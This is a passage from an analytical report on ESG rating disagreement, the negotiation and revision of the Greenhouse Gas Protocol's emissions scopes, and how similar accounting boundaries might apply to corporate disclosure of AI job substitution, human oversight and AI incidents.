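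The two studies may have reached different results because they measured different things. Bloomberg's score rises with the number of data points a company discloses. A long report may also explain how the company calculated a figure and why it changed, which gives raters a shared basis for judging it. Christensen and colleagues found that disagreement rose steadily with disclosure. They looked for a curve in which a company's first report reduces disagreement by settling basic questions and later additions increase it by giving raters more to argue about, but they did not find one.

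The companies also differed, because where reporting is voluntary, a company with a clear record has more reason to report than one with a confusing record, while a mandate brings in both. This would make voluntary reports look better at producing agreement than they are. Disagreement could also cause disclosure. *When ESG Ratings Disagree* (2026), a conference paper on Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2022, found more and better disclosure where raters disagreed more, and interpreted this as companies' response to the disagreement. If companies elsewhere do the same, part of the link that Christensen and colleagues found in their main models does not come from how raters read disclosures. Their test of mandates is less exposed to this problem, but it relies on only a few countries.

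Theory allows for both results. A later paper, *Voluntary ESG Disclosure and Heterogeneous Beliefs among ESG Investors* (Kimbrough, Tao and colleagues, 2025), cites two models by the economists Kim and Verrecchia. Public information can bring investors' views closer together in the 1991 model, but in the 1994 model it can drive them further apart if investors start from different beliefs. For example, two people who agree that fewer injuries are better will both mark a company up when its injury rate falls. But if one of them suspects that low rates come from staff who are afraid to report accidents, the same figure will move their views apart.

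Christensen and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain why governance disclosures did little to increase disagreement. They argue that investors and raters already share a view of what good governance is, which is hard to reconcile with Berg and colleagues' finding that raters agree least on governance. Kimbrough and colleagues also found no effect for governance. They offer a simpler reason in *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, which is that US companies already have to publish extensive governance information in their SEC filings, so the ESG report adds little.

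Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues conclude in their literature review, *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure*, that the effect of disclosure depends on the disclosure itself and on the institutions around it. That seems right, so it is too crude to describe what a standard does as "more disclosure". A standard could make companies report the same things, or report them in the same way, without changing how much they disclose.

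### Reporting the same items as other companies

*ESG Reporting Divergence* (Cheng, Lou and Yang, 2023) examines whether companies report the same things. It records which of 122 items that Bloomberg looks for were disclosed by each US company from 2006 to 2020. For every pair of companies in an industry, it calculates similarity as the number of items both disclosed divided by the number that at least one of them disclosed. If one bank discloses six items and another discloses five, and four of these are the same, they disclose seven different items between them, so their similarity is 4/7, or 0.57. A company's *reporting divergence* is 1 minus its average similarity to the other companies in its industry.

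Companies' disclosures can differ in basic ways. In the data Cheng and colleagues use to compare two chip makers in slides from 2024, Intel disclosed its nitrogen oxide emissions and a climate change policy, and AMD disclosed neither.

Five raters disagreed more about companies whose reporting diverged more from their peers', even after the researchers controlled for how much each company disclosed. This does not contradict Christensen and colleagues, because a company can add many data points without adding the ones its competitors report. But the effect was tiny, with disagreement rising by only 4.5% of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of divergence.

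The method probably understates what a standard could do because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, it records whether two companies disclose an item but not how they calculate it. Two banks that both publish a number of AI incidents would count as identical on that item even if one included every customer complaint and the other only court cases.

Reporting divergence affected how well ratings predicted later events much more than it affected disagreement among raters. When divergence increased by one standard deviation, ratings became 24% less informative about the following year's ESG performance, which the researchers measured from news coverage. Common reporting might therefore make every rating more accurate while raters continue to disagree almost as much as before.

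### Adopting a standard or paying for a check

In *ESG Rating Disagreement and Sustainability Reporting* (2025), Arena, Azzone and Piantoni tested standards more directly by comparing companies in two large share indexes, the European STOXX 600 and the American S&P 500, using ratings from five providers. Adopting a reporting standard had no effect on disagreement, but *assurance*, an outside auditor's check of the reported information, reduced it.

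The first result may reflect how little a company has to do to count as an adopter. Cheng and colleagues cite figures showing that 45% of the S&P 500 companies that reported ESG information for 2020 "mentioned or aligned with" the SASB Standards. Companies that only mention a standard could therefore be counted as adopters alongside those that apply all of it. This would also explain why Kimbrough and colleagues found that GRI's standards helped when companies used them at an advanced level.

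Companies that adopt a standard voluntarily also differ from those that don't. Bochkay, Choi and Hales, in *When companies choose their reporting standards*, found that SASB adopters had fewer sustainability violations and lower emissions, disclosed more, and had share prices that carried more information about the company. Any comparison of adopters with other companies has to separate the effect of the standard from all the other differences between them.

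The evidence for assurance is stronger. Two teams using different samples both found that assurance was associated with less disagreement among raters, and Kimbrough and colleagues found that the association was strongest when accounting firms provided the assurance. But self-selection is a problem here too, because companies with orderly records have less reason to avoid an audit, and raters might have agreed about them anyway. Assurance also doesn't appear to be companies' first response to disagreement. The Chinese companies facing disagreement mostly issued more visible reports, such as stand-alone ones, and did less to make the information more credible.

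News from 2026 suggests that reports can become less informative even as more companies adopt disclosure standards. In June, *Global sustainability reporting edges towards uniform standards, study finds* (Umesh, 2026) reported that many large companies were moving towards the ISSB and European standards. A month later, *Sustainability reports getting fluffier* (Cohn, 2026) reported that sustainability reports contained less specific quantitative information and more puffery. If Kimbrough and colleagues are right about tone, this change in reports would increase disagreement among raters.

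### The European Union's mandate

The largest test of mandatory standards is in the European Union, where the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to report under the ESRS and obtain assurance. According to ESG News' *Early CSRD Filings Reveal How Mandatory EU Disclosure Is Reshaping Corporate Sustainability*, researchers examined more than 1,100 early filings and found them about 30% longer than the same companies' earlier sustainability reports and much more uniform. Maximilian Müller, an accounting researcher at the University of Cologne who worked on the analysis, called the filings "less PR, more 10-K-like", referring to the annual financial report US companies file.

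Most companies used to choose their own indicators. Müller gives energy intensity, the energy a company uses relative to its output or revenue, as an example of an indicator that readers can now compare fairly well between companies. Many companies also restated figures they had already published. Müller welcomes this as an improvement in quality, but it also means that raters had been using numbers the companies later changed.

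Companies can still publish their own accounts of their impact under the new rules. Bayer put its CSRD disclosures in its 2025 annual report, but it also released three documents that followed other frameworks and a separate impact report. Anyone rating Bayer can therefore draw on one standardized source and several others. Auditors also give the CSRD disclosures only *limited assurance*, a less thorough check than the audit of financial statements.

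These findings support the second step of the argument, that standards improve data, but they do not test the third, because the analysis covers companies' filings and not their ratings. The best evidence for the third step comes from Cheng and colleagues, who studied how an earlier EU reporting law affected US industries in which many companies had European subsidiaries. After the law, companies in those industries became more alike in what they reported, though only on environmental items, and raters disagreed less about their environmental performance. This evidence is indirect because European rules reached these companies through their subsidiaries, and other changes in the same industries could have contributed.

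In early 2026 the EU shrank the trial by limiting the mandate to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, which released most of the companies originally due to report. EFRAG, the body that drafts the European standards, had already proposed cutting the mandatory data points by 61%. Companies below the threshold can still report voluntarily, but the better-organized ones are more likely to do so. Researchers can compare ratings of companies just above the threshold with ratings of similar companies just below it, but the cut in data points will make any result harder to interpret. If Christensen and colleagues are right, raters might agree more simply because they have fewer figures to interpret.

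### What a common definition of AI figures could settle

Even with common definitions, raters would have plenty of room to disagree about each of the three AI quantities.

| Quantity | A common definition could settle | Raters could still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| AI substitution | Whether the figure counts jobs, hours or tasks | Whether a high figure shows good management or harm to staff |
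| Human oversight | What counts as a reviewed or corrected decision | Whether few corrections mean accurate AI or inattentive staff |
| AI incidents | How serious an event must be, and whether near misses count | Whether a high count shows unsafe AI or careful detection |

Suppose two insurers use AI to propose claims decisions, which employees review, and both report accurately under identical rules. Employees changed 2% of the proposals at the first insurer and 9% at the second. One rater prefers the first because its AI seems to make fewer mistakes, while another prefers the second because its employees seem to be paying attention. Both raters accept the percentages, but to settle their disagreement they would need to know how many of the proposals were wrong at each insurer.

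Even with standardized disclosure, raters would also still choose which companies to compare. Kim and colleagues conclude that comparable ESG ratings need common industry classifications and peer groups in addition to standardized measurement.

AI disclosure today consists mostly of principles and policies, the kind of input that raters find easiest to agree on. When companies start to publish figures, disagreement among raters may well rise for some years, because there is no settled view yet of what a good figure looks like. Christensen and colleagues expect the effect of ESG disclosure on disagreement to weaken, and perhaps reverse, as analysts develop common ways of reading it. A standard setter who took the early disagreement as a sign of failure might retreat to asking whether each company has an oversight policy, which would increase agreement but tell readers less. Christensen and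 colleagues similarly warn that raters may turn to inputs because outcomes are so hard to agree on.

Agreement among raters is a poor goal for other reasons. In the economic model behind *The Market for ESG Ratings*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, two raters competing for the same investors may both cover every subject instead of specializing, and together produce less information as a result. Investors can also bypass the raters. Kimbrough and colleagues' 2025 paper found that ESG reports reduced disagreement among ESG fund managers mostly directly, and only in small part by bringing raters closer together. *Investors increasingly look beyond ESG ratings scores, says ERM* (Sustainability Online, October 2026) described investors turning from headline scores to the underlying data.

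A better test of an AI metric would compare measurements instead of ratings. Two accountants would work separately from the same company records and the same written definition to calculate the figure. If one finds 40 AI incidents and the other finds 15, the definition needs more work. The standard is working if both find 40, even if one rater calls the company reckless and another praises it for finding so many.

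## How the emissions scopes were negotiated

In 1999, the cement maker Holcim surveyed its own operations and found seven methods of measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which gave widely varying results for the same activities. Thousands of organizations now follow one set of rules, the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol. It is the closest precedent for AI disclosure, where a standard setter would also have to get companies to count the same thing in the same way. Companies, environmental groups and officials negotiated the rules and gave up some comparability to reach agreement.

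*Private Standards in the Climate Regime* (Green 2010) reconstructs the negotiations largely from interviews with participants. Many of them had run the project or promoted it inside their companies, so they had reason to remember it favorably.

### From BP's accounts to a common standard

By the mid-1990s, governments had guidelines for measuring a country's emissions and some rudimentary methods for projects such as planting forests, but there was almost nothing for a whole company. BP ran into this problem in 1997, when it set out to cut its emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. It planned to do this through an internal trading scheme, in which its business units would buy and sell permission to emit. The units' emissions had to be measured before they could trade, so BP wrote a reporting method within months. By the end of the year, it had worked out its emissions for 1990,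 1994, 1995 and 1996.

In October 1998, BP, General Motors, Monsanto and the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organization, pledged to develop a common method. WRI then learned that the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, an association of large companies, was planning one too. In WRI's history of the project, David Moorcroft of the business council recalls talking with WRI's Janet Ranganathan in a London pub about joining forces. Industry and campaigners mostly attacked each other at the time, and he hoped a practical task would get them working together. Ranganathan told Green that two rival efforts would have amounted to "a distandard".

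Governments had not set emissions rules for companies. The European Union and a group of countries led by the United States disagreed about whether countries should be allowed to meet climate targets by trading emissions, and the UN's climate secretariat lacked the staff and the mandate to write rules for companies. Many companies still expected regulation and wanted a say in it. Moorcroft told Green that it was "much easier to influence regulation at the early stages" than to undo a proposal that regulators had already made.

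People with a stake in the outcome wrote the first drafts. According to Green, the talks did not turn into a contest between interests because participants took part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and because most of the early ones came from organizations that wanted to lead on climate change. A group of volunteers agrees more easily, but companies that opposed any climate policy had little part in the agreement and could contest it later.

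Several companies "road-tested" the draft by trying to calculate their own emissions and reporting what did and didn't work. Accounting firms reviewed it to see whether others could replicate the results. Industry associations helped write calculation tools for aluminium, cement, wood products and other sectors. In 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) became a major funder and promised to use the rules in its own voluntary reporting programme, which reassured companies that the work would not be wasted. The first edition appeared in September 2001 and listed more than 300 contributors from about 200 organizations. WRI had invited so many partly to improve the text and partly because people who had helped write the rules were likely to use them.

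The opposition surfaced afterwards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national standards bodies, which decided to write its own method. Two participants blamed the oil and gas industry, and a third blamed ISO's defensiveness about other people's standards. After about five years of negotiation, ISO adopted ISO 14064-1, which was almost identical to the Protocol. The main difference was that ISO required an outside check of the figures, which the Protocol left optional. By 2010, about 25 major reporting programmes were using the Protocol.

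### What the negotiators settled

A company reporting its emissions first has to decide which operations are its own. This is easy for a factory it owns outright but hard for a joint venture. The Protocol lets a company choose between two approaches. Under *equity share*, it counts emissions in proportion to how much of each operation it owns. Under *control*, it counts all emissions from operations it controls, financially or operationally, and none from the others.

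Suppose company A owns 40% of a refinery that emits a million tonnes a year, and company B owns the other 60% and runs it.

| A's approach | B's approach | A reports | B reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Equity | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Control | Control | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Equity | Control | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Control | Equity | 0 | 600,000 | 600,000 |

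Either approach gives the right total if both companies use it. If they choose different approaches, their combined direct emissions count 400,000 tonnes twice or not at all, although neither company has broken a rule.

The next decision is which emissions connected with those operations to count. Ranganathan remembers this as one of the harder moments in the negotiations, which the negotiators resolved by dividing emissions into three *scopes*. For a supermarket chain, scope 1 covers emissions from its own boilers and lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain, including the farms, the packaging factories and the hauliers it hires, and emissions from the use of its products.

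The scopes keep two companies from reporting the same tonne of emissions under the same scope. When a hired haulier burns diesel to deliver a supermarket's goods, the emissions fall under the haulier's scope 1 and the supermarket's scope 3. Adding up scope 1 across all companies therefore counts them once, provided that the companies draw their boundaries in the same way. Adding up all three scopes counts them at least twice, which is acceptable for someone who wants to know what a company could influence but makes the total useless as a measure of an economy's emissions.

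Companies had to report scopes 1 and 2, while scope 3 was voluntary. Walenta (2021) studied this choice through archives and interviews in *The making of the corporate carbon footprint*. Walenta argues that sorting emissions by legal ownership and control protected companies' financial interests by defining their responsibility narrowly. Ranganathan argues nearly the opposite, that the scopes widened companies' idea of their responsibility from their own premises to the whole value chain, because people learn from even a voluntary category that the emissions exist.

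Both accounts fit the facts, but which is more convincing depends on the date. In 2001, hardly anyone knew how to calculate scope 3 emissions, and Green still described the methods as nascent in 2010. Requiring companies to report them from the start would have produced many guesses. But the Protocol gained a separate scope 3 standard in 2011, and since then practical difficulty alone has been a weaker reason to leave scope 3 optional.

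### How flexibility won adoption

The Protocol was designed so that companies could follow it without adopting every part. It uses "shall" for what a company must do to claim that it follows the rules, and offers the rest as guidance. Green counts this among the reasons the talks succeeded. A group that disliked an optional part didn't need to fight it, because its members could leave it out.

As a result, two companies could both follow the Protocol and publish figures that mean different things. One might use equity share and report scope 3, while the other used control and left scope 3 out. Twenty-five years later the problem remains, at least for scope 3. Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026) warns investors that two companies in the same sector with similar operations can report different totals.

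When Green was writing, seven emissions trading schemes were operating. Five measured emissions at individual facilities and one measured them project by project. Only the Chicago Climate Exchange, which companies joined voluntarily, measured emissions across whole companies, and it used the Protocol. The people Green interviewed generally thought company-wide figures unsuitable for compulsory trading, because judgements about what to include can lead two companies to claim the same tonne. The designers of these schemes chose what to measure before they chose a standard, so they did not reject the Protocol as such. But where emissions had a price and the law required companies to account for them, the designers preferred to measure them at individual facilities.

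The same preference could arise with AI. A regulator that wanted to base a penalty or levy on a figure might find it easier to deal with a single call centre or claims department than with a multinational group.

### Two figures for the same electricity

Emissions from purchased electricity are harder to attribute than those from burning gas in a boiler, because power from wind farms and coal plants mixes on the grid and nobody can tell which plant supplied a particular factory. In many countries, a renewable generator receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it produces and can sell the certificate separately from the power. A factory that buys certificates can say it has paid for renewable electricity, even though the power reaching it is the same as its neighbour's.

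In 2015, the Protocol's managers issued guidance that dealt with this by requiring two figures. The *location-based* figure multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions rate of its grid. The *market-based* figure depends on the company's contracts and certificates, and companies must report it wherever such contracts are available.

A factory that uses 100,000 MWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh has location-based emissions of 40,000 tonnes. If it buys certificates for 100,000 MWh generated during the year, its market-based emissions are zero. Those certificates could all come from solar farms on summer afternoons, even though the factory also runs on winter nights. If the rules required certificates to match the factory's use hour by hour, the same certificates might cover only 60% of that use.

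| Method | Calculation | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 100,000 × 0.4 | 40,000 |
| Market-based, matched over the year | 0 × 0.4 | 0 |
| Market-based, 60% matched by the hour, the rest at the grid average | 40,000 × 0.4 | 16,000 |
| Market-based, 60% matched by the hour, the rest at an assumed fossil rate | 40,000 × 0.7 | 28,000 |

The last row is closer to what the Protocol's managers have since proposed. The grid average includes wind and solar power that other customers have already claimed through certificates, so using it for the unmatched 40% would count some clean power twice. Under the proposal, a company would use the average emissions rate of unclaimed power or, if that is unknown, a fossil fuel rate.

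Requiring both figures meant the negotiators didn't have to decide which one was right. The location-based figure is useful for comparing two factories on the same grid, but it gives no credit to a company whose contract gets a new wind farm built. The market-based figure gives that credit, but it gives just as much to a company that buys cheap certificates from a decades-old dam. Each figure is reasonable for a different purpose. The problem arises when a company advertises a market-based total of zero as though it described the power the company used. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Technical Working Group Progress Update* acknowledges that companies often use market-based claims in publicity and targets, although the totals don't directly represent changes in emissions to the atmosphere.

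### Reopening the electricity rules

GHG Protocol, now also the name of the organization that maintains the standards, began revising the 2015 guidance in 2022 and gave the work to about 45 experts. After two years, they proposed that large organizations match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and that the power come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller organizations could still match annually, and companies with existing long-term contracts would get some protection. In May 2025, the standards board that oversees the experts unanimously backed hourly matching, according to GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026).

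The 60-day public consultation opened on 20 October 2025, and companies soon complained that it was too short. The November 2025 minutes of GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) record five votes for an extension, four against and two abstentions, which was not enough to pass. The chair later explained that the vote was only a recommendation to the steering committee. The consultation was extended to 31 January 2026.

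The GHG Protocol's consultation on its Scope 2 overhaul drew 1,072 responses from 56 countries. Only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Opponents most often argued that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy, that the data and audits would be a burden, and that it should be optional.

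The consultation responses were not a representative sample of opinion, though. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) shows that companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, while non-profits and academics sent 13%. Europe and North America supplied 70%, and sub-Saharan Africa supplied only seven responses. The people who would have to do the extra work were therefore heavily represented, but they were not the only sceptics, since non-profits and academics were about evenly split.

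Besides cost, respondents disagreed about how the rules would affect investment in clean power. Some thought that strict matching would push companies to finance new clean power where and when they use electricity. Others thought that loose rules would attract more buyers and so bring more money to renewable energy worldwide. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) acknowledges that its proposal, which combined a strict rule with many exemptions, may not fully satisfy either side.

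The board's answer in July 2026 resembled the one from 2015. The July minutes of GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) describe an informal poll in which a large majority supported, in principle, developing two market-based metrics that would entitle companies to make different claims. The board took no formal vote and sent the work back to the experts, who were due to meet in September. GHG Protocol appears to have announced no further decision on scope 2 by early December.

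The board also left open whether both metrics would be compulsory, both optional, or only the first compulsory. This choice affects comparability more than the details of either metric do. Readers can compare the same figure across all companies if both metrics are compulsory, but if both are optional, a company can calculate the two and publish the lower one.

The Science Based Targets initiative, which vets companies' climate targets, avoids part of this argument. Its new net-zero standard makes hourly matching optional for now, as Trellis notes. But the standard will also require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation by the hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*). The factory in the example could still report zero emissions, but it would have to publish the 60% as well.

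### The merger with ISO

On 29 July 2026, GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it and ISO would combine their corporate standards into one. The new standard will replace ISO 14064-1 and the Protocol's separate documents on company accounts, scope 2 and scope 3. ISO had spent five years negotiating ISO 14064-1 before adopting nearly the same text as the Protocol's. The two organizations plan to hold a single consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the standard in the last quarter of 2028.

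Companies will probably report more figures under the new standard. GHG Protocol is developing separate statements for physical emissions, emissions adjusted for certificates and similar contracts, and the estimated effect of a company's actions, such as investing in a solar farm on another continent. More than 80% of respondents to an earlier request for comments supported some version of this, according to GHG Protocol's *Steering Committee* (2026). Until the details are ready, GHG Protocol (2026) advises companies that want to start early to report the three separately and not to subtract one from another.

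Publishing a new version of the Protocol will not change the law by itself. The ISSB and European standards rely on the existing version, and KPMG's *GHG Protocol ISO agreement* points out that the ISSB and the European Commission would each have to consult and decide whether to adopt the new one. Companies could therefore still be reporting under the 2004 and 2015 texts at the end of the decade.

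### Compulsory scope 3 reporting in the United States

In March 2022, the SEC proposed that larger listed companies report their scope 3 emissions if these were material or if the company had set a target that included them. Supporters argued that an oil company's figures mean little without the emissions from burning its oil. Companies objected to the cost and to legal liability for numbers that depend on other people's data. Farm groups feared that large food companies would demand data from small farms that the rule did not cover.

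The objectors won, and the SEC left scope 3 out of its final rule in March 2024. It suspended even that version a month later while courts heard challenges to it, and voted in March 2025 to stop defending it.

California has gone further with a 2023 law, SB 253, which covers companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, whether or not they are publicly listed. As passed, it requires them to report scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups have challenged the law in court, arguing among other things that it compels companies to speak. The state's regulator was still changing the detailed rules in 2026 and released its latest modifications on 27 July, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026).

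In 2001, a company that disliked scope 3 could ignore it, so it had little reason to spend money fighting the definition. About 70 jurisdictions now require carbon disclosure in some form, so a company has more to lose if a definition goes against it. This may also help explain why hourly matching met so much more resistance in public than it had on the standards board.

### Whether a negotiated standard is arbitrary

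If other people had negotiated the Protocol, its rules would have been different. That does not by itself show that the figures are arbitrary, meaning that there is no better reason for them than for the alternatives.

Much of a company's emissions total depends on physical facts that could not be negotiated. Burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide whoever owns the lorry. The negotiators bargained over which company reports it. Counting by control assigns emissions to whoever is best placed to cut them, and counting by equity assigns them to whoever profits from them. Someone with no stake in the matter could accept either argument.

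Letting each company choose between the two is harder to justify in this way. Allowing the choice helped the negotiators agree, but it gives readers no information about emissions, and it is why 400,000 tonnes go uncounted in the refinery example. A convention such as driving on the left has no deep justification either, but it works because every driver follows it. A standard that lets each company choose its own method loses that benefit.

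If Walenta is right, the boundaries were narrow because that suited the companies, which is a more serious charge than arbitrariness. A 2026 dispute over how to count the carbon in forests has raised the same suspicion. *Dispute over counting forest carbon roils global standard-setter* (Accounting Today, 2026) reports that a scientist resigned from WRI over the issue. *Did the Forestry Industry Just Get to Write Its Own Emissions Rules?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports two resignations, accusations of industry capture and allegations of secret working groups.

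GHG Protocol has responded to these accusations by gathering more evidence. By November 2025, a subgroup of its standards board had failed to agree even on a summary of its own disagreements. The organization has since approved a request for information that runs until February 2027. In October, a coalition of civil society organizations published principles for governing corporate standards, including balanced participation and safeguards against conflicts of interest. WRI (2026) welcomed the principles.

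One way to tell a fair compromise from a biased one is to check whether the reason for a rule concerns what the figure measures. Leaving scope 3 optional in 2001 meets this test because nobody could yet measure those emissions well. Letting companies match clean power certificates to their electricity use over a whole year is harder to justify this way. Its defenders say stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power. If so, that is a good reason to publish a figure for clean power purchases, but it does not make zero a valid measure of the emissions from a factory's electricity.

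### What AI reporting shares with carbon accounting

Green's account suggests five conditions that helped the Protocol succeed, and a sixth so basic to carbon accounting that it is easy to overlook.

| Condition | Carbon, 1998–2001 | AI deployment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies expect regulation and want to prepare | Yes | Yes, for many companies |
| No established rival | Almost none | No AI topic in the main standards |
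| Organizers whom both business and campaigners accept | WRI and the business council | Partnership on AI is a candidate |
| A regulator that promises to use the result | The EPA | None apparent |
| Companies that have already tried to measure | BP and a few others | Few published figures |
| An agreed unit | The tonne of carbon dioxide | None |

The first three conditions look promising. Investors want common AI indicators much as companies in the 1990s wanted a common method for emissions, and Partnership on AI already works with both companies and campaigners. Definitions should be easier to agree on now, while they are voluntary, than after a regulator makes them compulsory.

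The fourth could change quickly. The EPA's money helped, but its promise to use the Protocol probably mattered more to companies, because it lowered their risk of building a reporting system and then having to replace it. A labour ministry or a financial regulator could make a similar promise about AI metrics without spending much.

Experience with measurement will take longer to build. When drafting of the emissions scopes began, BP had several years of its own figures, and Holcim could describe the problems caused by seven competing methods. Companies that deploy AI publish hardly any numbers on its effects, though some may keep internal counts of AI errors or hours saved. Until a few of them publish such counts and explain how they made them, negotiators would be arguing about metrics that nobody has tested in practice.

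The largest difference between negotiating the emissions scopes and negotiating AI disclosure is that AI impacts have no common unit. The Protocol could build on guidelines that governments already used for national emissions, and scientists had agreed on rates for converting methane and other gases into carbon dioxide, so its negotiators were free to argue about boundaries. Negotiators working on AI would also have to settle boundaries, such as whether to count a supplier's AI, but first they would have to agree on what to measure. No accepted rate converts jobs into hours or tasks, and human oversight has no natural unit. Incidents can be counted, but counting a wrong delivery date and a wrong diagnosis as one incident each ignores the difference in harm.

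Negotiators of an AI standard would also have less time. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol took three years from the pledge to the first edition, and the revision of its electricity rules will take six if the current timetable holds. Carbon accountants can take this long because burning a litre of diesel will release as much carbon dioxide in 2028 as it did in 2022. An AI standard that took six years to write and defined its metrics by the type of system in use would be out of date before anyone applied it. Definitions based on the work people used to do, the errors they can still correct and the harm to customers would last longer.

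## Whose AI use a company should count

The emissions scopes sort a company's emissions by who controls the source, and AI use could seemingly be sorted the same way. A company runs some AI systems itself, buys other AI as a service, and deals with suppliers and customers that use their own AI. If the analogy holds, a standard setter could borrow boundaries that accountants already understand.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that applies the three scopes to jobs, oversight or incidents. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) and *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) both place bought AI services in scope 3, under purchased goods and services, but they count only greenhouse gases. The draft from Partnership on AI extends disclosure to vendors and customers but sets no boundary for any metric. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest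 companies respond to AI risks, places AI disclosure at the start of the path climate reporting took, from inconsistent voluntary reports to a common framework and then a mandate.

The analogy does not fit bought AI well. Bought electricity has its own scope because the emissions occur at the power station, whereas bought AI affects jobs at the buyer. A bank that rents a model to answer calls loses the same jobs as a bank that runs the model on its own machines. For AI substitution, rented and self-run AI therefore belong in one category, the AI a company uses in its own operations. The useful distinction is between those operations and other companies' operations, such as a call centre that a contractor runs for the bank.

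### The bank and its contractor

Suppose AI eliminates 200 jobs in a bank's telephone service, 50 on the bank's payroll and 150 at a contractor. In practice, it is hard to establish that AI caused all the losses.

| Boundary | Bank | Contractor | AI supplier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company counts its own payroll | 50 | 150 | 0 | 200 |
| The bank also counts its supply chain | 200 | 150 | 0 | 350 |
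| The AI supplier also counts jobs its product replaced | 200 | 150 | 200 | 550 |

All three rows describe the same 200 people. The payroll boundary gives the right total across companies but makes banks hard to compare. A second bank that ran an identical service entirely in-house would report 200, and a third that outsourced all of it would report none. Reichelstein (2025) likewise points out in *Innovations in Corporate Carbon Accounting* that a company that answers only for its direct emissions can lower its figure just by outsourcing. If the supply chain is included, all three banks report 200, but the total across companies counts some people more than once.

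The bank could report the 50 jobs on its own payroll and the 150 at its contractor on separate lines. Someone comparing banks would add the two, while someone calculating a national total would use only the payroll line from every company. That total would still miss the contractor's 150 jobs if the contractor had 900 employees, because the EU's new reporting threshold is 1,000. Companies would also need to split the lines by country, since jobs at a contractor in Manila don't belong in a British total. A statistics office would probably do better to survey employers directly.

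Even the payroll line needs a rule for subsidiaries and joint ventures. According to Glenk's *Corporate Carbon Accounting* (2025), EU rules require companies to use the same organizational boundary for emissions as in their financial reports, while the ISSB lets them choose. The EU's approach suits AI disclosure better because it removes the choice that left 400,000 tonnes uncounted in the refinery example.

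The contractor's figure of 150 jobs may depend on how it divides job cuts among its clients. Suppose it cut 300 jobs in a call centre that serves several clients, and the bank accounts for half of the calls but a third of the revenue. The bank's share is 150 jobs by calls and 100 by revenue. The same problem arises when a cloud company reports emissions from AI and other computing together. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* lets companies divide those emissions by usage or by revenue, but a standard for jobs would have to choose one method.

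### When double counting matters

Carbon accounting still provokes heated arguments about who is responsible for which emissions. Worland (2026) writes in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight* that open conversations with chief executives can turn guarded or go quiet when he brings up the subject.

GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* defends double counting with the example of an electrical appliance. The power company, the appliance's user, its manufacturer and the shop that sold it all count the same emissions, and each can reduce them in a different way. The manufacturer, for example, can make the appliance more efficient, and the user can run it less. Double counting does no harm here because each figure covers emissions that one company could influence. In the bank's case, the contractor can move staff to other clients and the bank can write notice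 periods or retraining into the contract, so both have reason to report the 150.

Double counting makes a national total unusable. A labour ministry that added up the bank's 200 and the contractor's 150 would overstate the losses by 75%. It couldn't fix this with a standard correction, because the error depends on how much companies outsource. If the contractor had employed all 200 people, the ministry would have counted the same loss as 400. GHG Protocol says that nobody should add up companies' scope 3 emissions to get a regional total.

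Double counting also matters when money depends on the figure. GHG Protocol tells companies to settle in a contract who owns emissions cuts that earn credits. If a government paid employers to retrain staff replaced by AI, the bank and the contractor could both claim for the same 150 people unless they had agreed in a contract which of them could.

Glenk worries about the opposite outcome, that when responsibility is shared, nobody acts or reports. Steel and cement makers often leave out emissions from waste they burn as fuel, arguing that a nearby incinerator would have burned it anyway. The incinerator's operators point out that they no longer burn it. Similarly, a bank could say that staffing is the contractor's business, while the contractor could say that the bank's price left it no choice. If the payroll line were compulsory, each job would at least appear in someone's report.

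### What carbon has that AI lacks

A company calculates its emissions by multiplying the amount of each activity (*q* in Glenk's notation) by an emission factor (*e*), which is the emissions per unit of activity, and adding up the results. For example, a lorry that burns 10,000 litres of diesel, at 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre, emits 27,000 kilograms.

This arithmetic rests on four premises, and none of the three AI quantities satisfies them all.

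| Premise | AI substitution | Human oversight | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical quantity | Partly: jobs and hours can be counted, but not work that people would have done | No, it is an ability | Partly: events can be counted once defined and noticed |
| One common unit | Hours are a candidate | None | The event, regardless of severity |
| Addition across sites | Yes, in one unit and by payroll | No | Yes, if each event is entered once |
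| Published conversion factors | None | None | None |

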